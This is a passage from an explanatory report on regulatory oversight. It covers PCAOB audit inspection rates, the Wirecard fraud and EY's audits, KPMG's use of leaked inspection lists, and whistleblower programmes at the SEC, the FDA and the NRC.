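| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | 23% |

The PCAOB later revised the 2024 figure for all firms to 38%. Before it peaked, the Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

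The PCAOB runs a separate inspection programme for the auditors of broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers. Its inspectors found faults in 66% of the broker-dealer audits they chose to inspect in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The 2025 figure covers 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026).

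Inspectors pick most audits for their risk, and one firm's riskiest clients may be quite unlike another's, so the rates don't show that BDO's audits are about four times as likely to be faulty as the Big Four's. For this reason, the PCAOB warns against comparing firms or years. The smaller samples are also less precise, since a single audit moves Grant Thornton's rate by almost four percentage points. Broker-dealer audits cover a different kind of business and include reports on whether the broker follows rules such as those protecting customers' assets.

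The rate for all inspected firms depends on which firms the PCAOB inspects, and it inspects many small ones only every third year. The rate is also a poor measure of how much of investors' money is at risk. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, but they performed only a third of the audits inspected in 2025.

### Could chance explain the fall in 2025?

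EY had the largest fall among the Big Four, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64. If nothing had changed between the two years, the best estimate of its underlying rate would be the combined one, 21 out of 128, or 16.4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two samples of 64 would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.164 × 0.836 × (1/64 + 1/64)) ≈ 0.0655.

The actual gap was 0.281 − 0.047 = 0.234, about 3.58 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 2,900 times.

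George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, gives odds of 1 in 6,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The calculation gives about the same odds if one counts only falls. Both figures make luck look a little less likely than it is, because EY stands out only after one has seen all four firms' results. Multiplying the earlier probability by four to allow for this gives about 1 in 700, so luck is still a poor explanation.

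More seriously, the calculation assumes random samples, but inspectors chose most of these audits for their risk. If the audits they chose in 2025 were less risky, the rate could have fallen without any change in EY's work. The PCAOB's reports on the four firms, including *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), show how inspectors selected the deficient audits. The combined totals are below.

| How inspectors chose the audit | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
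|---|---|---|
| For its risk | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| At random or by the special team | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The PCAOB chose the same number of audits because they were risky in both years, so a shift towards random selection doesn't explain the fall. The rate also fell among the audits in the second row, which are closer to a fair sample. But there are too few of them to rule out chance, which would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

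### Better audits or a weaker regulator

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion programme it launched in 2024. CFO Dive reports that the firm standardised its audits, cut unnecessary steps to concentrate on the main risks, and spent more on training and pay. EY's deficiency rate had started high and had already fallen in each of the two years after 2022. Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 25 of the 54 EY audits they reviewed in 2022.

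Kramer doubts that all four firms could have improved so much at once. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate for 2025 would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%. He points out that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. He suspects that the new board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after the firms challenged them. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this time two were dated 21 May, PwC's was dated 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks challenges to the findings may explain the gaps, but he acknowledges that he is speculating about a confidential process.

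The PCAOB did discipline auditors less often after its chair left in July 2025. It completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits that year before the chair left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Enforcement is separate from inspection, though, and the drop may only reflect a new chair's different priorities.

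The new board is unlikely to have removed most of the missing findings, because deficiencies were reported to be falling before its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that the acting chair described a fall in deficiencies in September 2025. A week later EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). That meant at most six deficient audits out of 64, and EY ended up with three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had told the firm, later intervention could explain a drop of at most three deficient audits, out of a total drop of 15.

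The forecast can't rule out that inspectors had already become more lenient during 2025. They were following priorities that staff published in December 2024, under the old leadership, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities*. But the chair left partway through the year, and inspectors who feared for their jobs may have been less willing to argue over borderline findings.

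Results for other firms don't settle the question. At smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, the rate fell from 52% to 18%, an even larger drop in percentage points. This counts against the idea that only the most politically influential firms benefited, but it is consistent with inspectors becoming more lenient towards everyone. Outside the United States, the rate at firms in the big global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. The cause of the fall may therefore be specific to the United States, but it could be either the US regulator or the US firms' own reforms. EY had standardised its methods worldwide, so one might have expected some improvement abroad too.

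The Center for Audit Quality set out the profession's position in August, before Kramer published his doubts. It treated the lower rates as evidence that firms were fixing the problems inspectors had found. It also warned that the results may not represent a firm's audits overall or allow comparisons from year to year. That warning is right, and it makes the lower rates weaker evidence that firms were fixing those problems.

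In October 2026, Logothetis said the PCAOB was still trying to find out what had caused the results. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the draft reports and comment forms, which the firms may share. Comparing the drafts with the published reports would show whether anyone had removed findings, but not whether an inspector had noticed a fault and decided not to write it down.

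### Plans to change the inspections

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control instead of faults in individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. He plans to base the new approach on changes to the quality-control rule that the SEC approved on 2 November 2026, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Fixing a bad system could improve hundreds of audits at once. But a firm can have good procedures on paper that its staff don't follow, and inspectors need to look at actual audits to find that out.

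He also wants to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients and decide what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know things that inspectors miss, as EY's 105 apparent breaches of the independence rules show. But if a firm expects frank assessments to attract inspectors, it has a reason to write milder ones.

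## Wirecard and KPMG: false accounts that passed audit, and inspections known in advance

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that it could not find €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the assets on its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. In 2017 it emerged that partners at KPMG in the United States had obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits due for inspection and improved the files before the inspectors saw them.

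### How Wirecard's missing money passed the audit

Wirecard processed card payments for online merchants. In countries where it had no licence, it claimed that partner companies handled payments for it and owed it a share of the income. It booked most of this business through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The presiding judge in the criminal trial said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

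A company that invents revenue has to show either unpaid customer bills, which the auditor will ask about, or cash in the bank. Wirecard said the cash was in accounts in Asia that a trustee held on its behalf as security against refunds to cardholders. This was its explanation for why the profits never reached its own accounts.

An auditor can test a claim like this by writing directly to the bank, using an address it found itself, so that the company never handles the letter or the reply. When a trustee holds the account, the auditor needs to know both that the money is there and that it belongs to the company. The trustee can help establish ownership, but the auditor still needs the bank to confirm that the money is there.

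Up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash was supposedly held at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not checked this directly with OCBC when it audited the 2016 to 2018 accounts, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists contracts, invoices, statements of account, and balance confirmations from partners and trustees as support for the company's partner business. These documents could make the file look thorough and agree with one another, yet still be false if the same group of people had produced or supplied them. A reply from the bank would have been stronger evidence than all of them together.

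EY had doubts about Wirecard's accounts but kept approving them until it refused to sign those for 2019. FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren* reports that in March 2017 EY told Wirecard's finance chief that the company had not properly documented some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016. At the end of that month EY again threatened to qualify its opinion, which would have warned investors of a problem, but it gave a clean opinion a few days later.

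### Journalists, short sellers and the special audit

The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2016, short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, published a report accusing the company of money laundering.

In early 2019 the newspaper reported that staff in Singapore were suspected of forging contracts. Its evidence included internal documents from a company lawyer there. Reporters also went to the address of a supposed business partner in the Philippines and found a private house. They had no right to see Wirecard's books, but they could check whether the companies named in them looked real.

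Wirecard denied the allegations and sued the newspaper for misusing trade secrets. After further articles that October, the company hired KPMG's German firm for a special investigation. Ravlic's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* describes management's attempts to delay the work. Investigators found transaction records missing, contracts incomplete and old bank statements unavailable, according to BTW Media.

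KPMG also looked at Wirecard's 2015 purchase of Indian businesses. Storbeck and McCrum (2020) reported that a fund in Mauritius appeared to have made about €300 million as a middleman in the €340 million deal, and that KPMG could not identify who owned the fund.

KPMG said in its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) that it could not establish whether the partner business's revenue was real, though it did not declare the business a fraud. On the morning Wirecard received the report, it told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. This was misleading, because KPMG had not received the documents it needed. Investors saw this once they could read the report, and the shares fell 26%, according to Busvine (2020), in *Wirecard shares crash 26% after critical KPMG audit*.

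By then Wirecard had changed its trustee, and the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. When EY pressed for confirmation from the banks themselves, they said the documents were forged and Wirecard was not a customer. On 16 and 17 June 2020, EY notified BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, that it had received false confirmations for €1.9 billion, according to official answers published by Fabio De Masi, then a member of parliament. Wirecard disclosed the gap on 18 June and filed for insolvency a week later.

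Klaus Nieding, a lawyer for shareholders, argues that EY should easily have found that the money was missing because another auditor soon did, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard’s Insolvency Manager Files Lawsuit Against EY in Germany*. That auditor, KPMG, showed only that the evidence was inadequate, and EY then learned from the banks that the money was missing. This makes EY's earlier audits harder to defend, because an ordinary audit test worked once EY insisted on it.

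### BaFin's action against the critics

In February 2019, after the reports about Singapore, BaFin banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It had never done this for a single company. Prosecutors in Munich had passed on to BaFin a claim from Wirecard that journalists were trying to extort money from it. That April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

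BaFin had reason to watch for manipulation, since short sellers can profit from false stories. But the ban on short selling also suggested to investors that the critics were the problem, and it made it harder for anyone who disbelieved the accounts to bet against the company. Landgraf, in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, sees the close connection between BaFin and the Munich prosecutors as a central reason Wirecard escaped action for so long.

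BaFin also asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts in February 2019. Under German law at the time, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined them first. BaFin could take over if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work or conclusions. It had taken over because of such doubts in five cases, according to the answers De Masi published, but it left Wirecard to the panel. The panel had roughly one person working on the case and had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months after BaFin's request.

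ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority, later criticised the panel's examination and BaFin's handling of the case. BaFin employees had also traded Wirecard shares, which the agency's rules then allowed. Its president, Felix Hufeld, left in 2021.

### The inquiry and EY's defence

Germany's parliament set up an inquiry into Wirecard in October 2020 and published the final report in June 2021 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). The 4,500-page report heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving Wirecard's accounts, according to the Daily Herald. Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat on the inquiry, said EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud". An accountant appointed by the inquiry had found that EY missed warning signs and relied too much on what managers told it.

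Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard from 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The head of APAS had already lost his job after telling the inquiry that he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into EY's audits.

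EY denies wrongdoing and says it was the victim of a sophisticated international fraud. It has argued that even a thorough audit may miss a fraud in which several parties work together. That is true, since an accomplice inside a bank could send the auditor a false confirmation. But the argument would be much stronger if EY had asked OCBC directly and received a forged reply.

### The trial and the investors' claims

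Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. Prosecutors say the three inflated the accounts for years and kept a loss-making company going with bank loans. One defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges. Braun says that the partner business was real and that others, led by the fugitive executive Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds without his knowledge.

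In early December 2026, after 298 days of hearings, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to dpa's *Wirecard*. The judges have repeatedly indicated that they don't believe Braun. According to Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess*, Braun's lawyer has pointed out that BaFin and EY didn't notice the fraud either. That could help Braun only if he relied on them to learn what was in his own company's accounts.

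Investors have little prospect of recovering their losses from what remains of Wirecard. About 50,000 shareholders claimed €8.5 billion, but roughly €650 million was left for creditors, according to Fiedler (2025), in *BGH*. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that these shareholders do not rank as ordinary creditors. The shareholders have concentrated on suing EY because it still has money.

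They suffered another setback in October 2026, when it became public that the same court had decided to keep EY out of the investors' model case. A model case settles questions common to many lawsuits. This one covered false information given to the market, and the courts reasoned that Wirecard, not EY, had published the accounts and the audit opinions, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*. Shareholders can still sue EY individually over its audit work.

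The claimants' lawyers welcomed the ruling because thousands of suspended lawsuits can now resume. But according to their own statement, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the court expects them to show that EY harmed investors intentionally and in breach of basic standards of decency. Intent is much harder to prove than an auditor's failure to carry out a test. The lawyers call the evidence overwhelming and hope to finish the cases in 2027. EY says the claims are unfounded.

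Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, is suing EY separately for €1.5 billion. He alleges that EY knowingly breached its duties and should not have given Wirecard clean opinions from 2015 onward, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Insolvenzverwalter fordert 1,5 Milliarden Euro von EY* (2023). EY had refused to show him its working papers, arguing that the law protected them. heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that in December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice largely sided with Jaffé and ordered EY to give him access. He may now be able to find out why EY gave Wirecard a clean opinion in 2017 after threatening to give a qualified one.

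### Germany's changes to the law

A law that took effect in July 2021 gave BaFin the power to search companies' premises and demand information from third parties when it suspects false accounts. Since January 2022, BaFin has examined suspect accounts itself, without waiting for a private panel. The law also restricts share trading by BaFin's employees.

Listed companies must now change auditors at least every ten years, and auditors face stricter limits on selling them other services. The limit on damages for a negligent auditor of a listed company rose from €4 million to €16 million, and it doesn't apply if the auditor was grossly negligent.

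These changes give auditors more reason to be careful and BaFin a better chance of acting on a warning, but they don't guarantee that an auditor will write to the bank to confirm a balance. Auditors already knew how to do this, so enforcing the existing standard may matter as much as the new law.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

KPMG's American firm, which is separate from the German one that investigated Wirecard, did poorly in PCAOB inspections. In 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 28 of the 52 KPMG audits they examined. The firm made improving its inspection results a priority and began hiring people who knew how the inspections worked.

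One of them was Brian Sweet, who joined from the PCAOB in 2015 and brought confidential documents, including information on which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year. Prosecutors said that senior partners asked him for this information soon after he arrived, and that one told him to remember who paid his salary. Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG later that year. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, told her which bank audits were due for inspection in 2016, and he also leaked selections for 2017.

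The 2016 leak came at a useful time for KPMG because auditors then had 45 days after signing off an audit to assemble the final file, and staff could still make legitimate additions. KPMG partners had the audits selected for inspection reviewed again and revised some of the working papers after the firm had issued its opinions. An inspector reading the finished file would have struggled to tell ordinary tidying from work prompted by the leak.

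Some of this work may have uncovered real mistakes. But an inspection is supposed to show how the firm performs when it doesn't know which audits will be checked. If KPMG repaired only the audits on the list, inspectors could learn little about the rest. Investors had also already received KPMG's opinions, which were supposed to rest on sufficient evidence when the firm signed them.

Confirming balances directly with the bank would have helped at Wirecard, but doing so for KPMG's clients would not have revealed that KPMG had seen the inspection list. Keeping that list secret would not have exposed Wirecard's missing money if the inspectors had accepted the trustee's documents, as EY did. A regulator needs evidence from outside the firm to catch false records, and it needs to keep its choice of test secret to learn how the firm normally works.

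Someone inside KPMG reported the leak in February 2017. The firm told the PCAOB and the SEC, and in April it dismissed five partners, including the head of its US audit practice, and one other employee.

### The penalty and the failed prosecutions

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. It admitted the facts and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, some of which the SEC had required after an earlier case. Staff had shared answers, and some had altered a web link to lower the score they needed to pass. A few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

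Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted David Middendorf, who had been in charge of audit quality at KPMG, and Wada of wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, and prosecutors argued that the PCAOB's confidential list counted as property.

The federal appeals court in New York rejected that theory in December 2022. It ruled in *United States v. Blaszczak*, a case about leaked plans for Medicare payments, that a regulator's confidential information about its plans was not property under the fraud laws. Prosecutors then accepted that the convictions of Middendorf and Wada could not stand, and the courts threw them out. The courts did not find that the KPMG leak was harmless or allowed, and KPMG's settlement with the SEC did not depend on the fraud convictions.

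### KPMG's inspection results

The share of inspected KPMG audits with serious deficiencies fell from 54% in 2014 to 38% in 2015, then rose to 43% in 2016 and 50% in 2017. The leaks therefore did not improve the firm's results for long, but they could have made the 2015 and 2016 figures look better than they should have.

In 2016, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 22 of 51 KPMG audits. If KPMG reworked ten of the other 29 before inspection, and five of them would otherwise have failed, the total without the leak would have been 27 of 51, or 53%, almost the same as in 2014. The leak's actual effect is unknown, because nobody can inspect the files as they would have been without it.

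KPMG's rate fell to 37% in 2018 and to 13% in 2025. These results are better evidence about the firm's work than the figures from the years of the leaks, although they have the same limits as any other firm's results.

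## Whistleblower programmes as a source of evidence for regulators

The PCAOB learned of the KPMG leak only after someone inside the firm reported it, and Japan's nuclear regulator needed an informant to learn how Chubu Electric had chosen its earthquake data. Several US agencies encourage whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing they usually know about from their work, and some agencies pay them.

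### What an insider can add

A regulator reads what a company chose to submit, but an employee may have seen a study the company left out or the original version of a record that someone later rewrote.

An informant can also save inspectors a lot of searching. In the earlier example of a drug trial with three fraudulent sites among 100, five random visits would probably miss all three. If a nurse at one of those sites phones the FDA, the first visit can go there. The inspector still has to find proof, but knows which charts to ask for.

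Insiders can be just as useful after an investigation has begun. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions among many companies, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff draft their legal demands for evidence. This saved the agency a lot of time. The whistleblower received no money, because the SEC had collected nothing from the defendants when it decided the award.

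### The SEC's programme

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim an award if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, which can be less than the amount the SEC ordered the company to pay. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by violators.

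The SEC normally pays the full 30% when that is no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that would reduce the award. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it reduced four awards for involvement in the misconduct and eight for late reporting.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, though they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The Dodd-Frank Act also lets them sue an employer that punishes them. A court can order the employer to reinstate them and pay twice the wages they lost. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Employees of listed companies who complain only to their managers must rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which doesn't double lost wages.

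| Fiscal year | Tips (approximate) | People who received awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | Over $158 million |

The award figures for 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the figures for 2026 from The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

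Two people sent the SEC about 14,000 of its whistleblower tips in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025. Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. In 2025 they sent about 15,000, an increase of about a third, while the total rose by only 8%.

Few of the tips concern the kind of fraud that auditors are supposed to catch. In 2025, whistleblowers put 11% of their tips in the category for companies' disclosures and accounts. More than half were about market manipulation or fraudulent offers of investments.

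The ratio of awards to tips, about one to 400, doesn't show what share of tips are useful, because awards often come years after the tips and a tip can help the SEC without leading to sanctions above $1 million. Award totals also vary too much to show a trend over three years. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had rejected all 24 claims it decided in that quarter, but it made more awards over the full fiscal year than in either of the previous two years. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still considers the agency less generous than in the days of "blockbuster awards", though Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in larger awards.

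### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the US government's behalf for defrauding the government, in what is called a qui tam suit. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates before deciding whether to take it over. If the department declines, the whistleblower can usually continue alone. An SEC informant can't do this if the agency doesn't pursue the tip.

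A company that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. The law often applies to drug companies because public programmes such as Medicare pay for their products. It is much less useful against a company that misleads only its investors, or a reactor operator that lies to the NRC without taking any public money.

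Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments also reached a record total of more than $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.3 billion came from suits whistleblowers began in that year or earlier. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. Janssen has appealed, so the government may never receive that money. Without the verdict, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

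### Ranbaxy

In 2004, Rajinder Kumar, head of research at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, asked his colleague Dinesh Thakur to find out whether the data the company had sent to regulators were genuine. Kumar was worried because international inspectors had found problems at a contract laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Katherine Eban told the story in *Dirty Medicine* (2013), an investigation for *Fortune*.

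Thakur's team looked, country by country, for the test records that should have supported the company's applications. They found invented or missing data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors. According to Eban, the directors did not act on them, and Kumar soon left. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name that August.

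| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to the FDA |
| February 2006 | The FDA inspects two Ranbaxy factories in India |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter about one of them |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey |
| April 2007 | Thakur files a False Claims Act suit |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from the two factories |
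| February 2009 | The FDA applies its Application Integrity Policy to one of the factories |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty, and the company settles Thakur's suit |

The FDA took three years to block the imports, even though Thakur could supply the company's own review of its data. Some delay was unavoidable, because the FDA had to confirm the fraud itself and most of the records and witnesses were in India. But patients went on taking drugs from the two factories in the meantime.

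The subsidiary admitted lying to the FDA about stability tests, which check whether a drug is still good after months of storage. Staff had run some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, but the company reported them as months apart. As with the technician who wrote "pass" without testing the pump, a reviewer could not have detected this from the company's report.

Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, made up of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million. Prosecutors charged no executives.

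### The NRC's allegation programme

The NRC doesn't pay for information. It takes reports from anyone, tries to keep their identity confidential, and can penalise a company that retaliates. Workers who want their job or lost wages back must complain to the Labor Department.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. They concern reactors, suppliers and other users of radioactive material. The agency substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, compared with between 18% and 26% in each of the previous four years. An unsubstantiated allegation isn't necessarily false, because the NRC may have lacked the evidence to confirm it.

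Companies themselves submitted 48% of the reports of deliberate or careless rule-breaking that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received in 2024, often because they had begun to investigate their own staff. They may have reported partly because an employee could otherwise have told the NRC first.

The NRC also uses the number of allegations from a site as a warning sign. Workers who trust their managers will usually tell them about a fault, so an unusually high number of reports to the NRC may mean that they are afraid to speak up at work. In 2024 the NRC looked more closely at two plants for this reason. At one, Saint Lucie in Florida, it confirmed that staff in the operations department felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. A low number is harder to interpret, because workers who are frightened enough might not tell the NRC either.

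### Do whistleblowers uncover much fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists 13%, regulators from outside finance (such as the FDA) 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

They then compared health care, where employees could often bring a False Claims Act suit, with industries where they usually couldn't. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The prospect of a reward probably explains part of this gap, but health care differs in other ways. Nurses and billing clerks, for instance, may see evidence of fraud more often than bank employees do. The study had to leave out frauds that nobody discovered, so it can't show what share of all fraud employees expose.

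*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employees' complaints with US enforcement cases over false financial accounts. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. The whistleblowers' evidence may have strengthened these cases, but employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds.

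Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of money more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, using confidential records of False Claims Act suits. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits, and that the government joined and settled a larger share of them. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, that share should have fallen.

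### Weak tips and slow decisions

Agencies still receive many useless tips, and staff have to read them to find the good ones. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips in 2025. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. The problem may be growing. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, Jarvis (2026) reports that lawyers for whistleblowers say artificial intelligence is causing a surge of tips, some of which they think may become "compelling" cases.

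Award claims add to the SEC's workload. In 2025 it turned down 275 people, nearly six for every one it paid. Some had given information that the enforcement staff never received or used. The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. But this doesn't stop someone from sending thousands of bad tips if they never claim an award.

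Whistleblowers may also want money, or revenge on a manager. This is a good reason to check what they report, but the regulator would have to do that anyway. Thakur stood to gain millions from his suit, and he was right that the stability tests were false. A reward might also tempt an employee to let a fraud grow in order to claim a share of a larger penalty. The SEC's deductions for delay are meant to discourage this.

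### Reporting inside the company

Companies object that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government before managers have a chance to fix the problem. This would be a loss, because a manager can often correct an honest mistake faster than a regulator can open a case. At KPMG, an internal report led to dismissals within two months.

The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally, but it may pay them more if they do. Employees who tell their company first also have 120 days to go to the SEC without losing their place to someone who reports in the meantime. But the 2018 court ruling gives them a reason to go to the SEC, because employees who tell only the company have weaker legal protection. Some companies also do nothing with internal reports. Ranbaxy's directors had Thakur's findings almost a year before the FDA heard from him, and staff at Chubu Electric objected to its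 earthquake documents more than six years before anyone told the regulator.

### Retaliation

Legal protection doesn't stop employers from punishing whistleblowers. Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could identify by name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That study predates the SEC's whistleblower programme, but some of the people who shared an SEC award of about $12 million in 2025 had also suffered hardship because they reported.

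Retaliation was the most common concern that people brought to the NRC in 2024. To get an investigation, workers must give facts suggesting that they raised a safety concern, that their employer knew, and that it punished them at least partly for raising it. Only 41% of the reactor complaints met this test. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints, but only about a quarter of those that met the test had closed. In 83% of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. These workers may have settled with their employer, found another job or given up.

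The NRC's investigators opened more retaliation cases in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but far fewer than before the pandemic, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). It is hard to know whether the drop since the pandemic reflects less retaliation or fewer people willing to complain about it.

An award can compensate a whistleblower for a lost career, but few whistleblowers get one, and it often comes years later. Anonymity can prevent that loss, but it works less well when only a handful of employees could have known what the informant reported, as was probably true of the earthquake simulations at Hamaoka.

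### What the regulator needs to act on a tip

A tip is of little use to someone who can't demand the records. For example, the *Financial Times* had internal documents from Wirecard but could not make the company hand over its financial records.

A regulator with the power to investigate also needs enough staff to use it. The SEC Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) warned that the loss of staff and contractors affected every major challenge the agency faced. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 456 in 2025 and 784 in 2023. Of the 235 that did not follow from an earlier case, at most 16 (fewer than 7%) were against listed companies or their subsidiaries. The SEC describes the decline as a choice to put quality before quantity, so staff losses may not be the main cause. But whistleblower awards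 are a share of the money the SEC collects, and it ordered much less to be paid in 2026, so potential whistleblowers can expect smaller rewards.

The regulator must also understand the evidence it receives. An NRC inspector at Davis-Besse said that photographs of the rust-coloured acid would not have seemed important to him.

Finally, a whistleblower programme can only help if someone inside the company notices the problem. Thakur knew that data were missing because his boss had told him to look for them. If everyone at a company shares a mistaken assumption, such as the bank's expectation that next year's losses will match those of the boom, nobody there will see anything to report.

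## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Insiders alerted regulators to the selected earthquake data at Hamaoka, the leaked inspection lists at KPMG and the invented stability tests at Ranbaxy. The problems in the other cases came out through an FDA inspection, a repair, newspaper reports and the reviewers' own doubts.

The table below compares eight cases. It excludes routine FDA reviews and PCAOB inspections because they involve no single failure to trace. The last column shows the time from the start of the problem, where known, to when the reviewer learned of it.

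| Case | Who held the source records | What the reviewer recalculated | Who chose the sample | What went wrong | How it came to light | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
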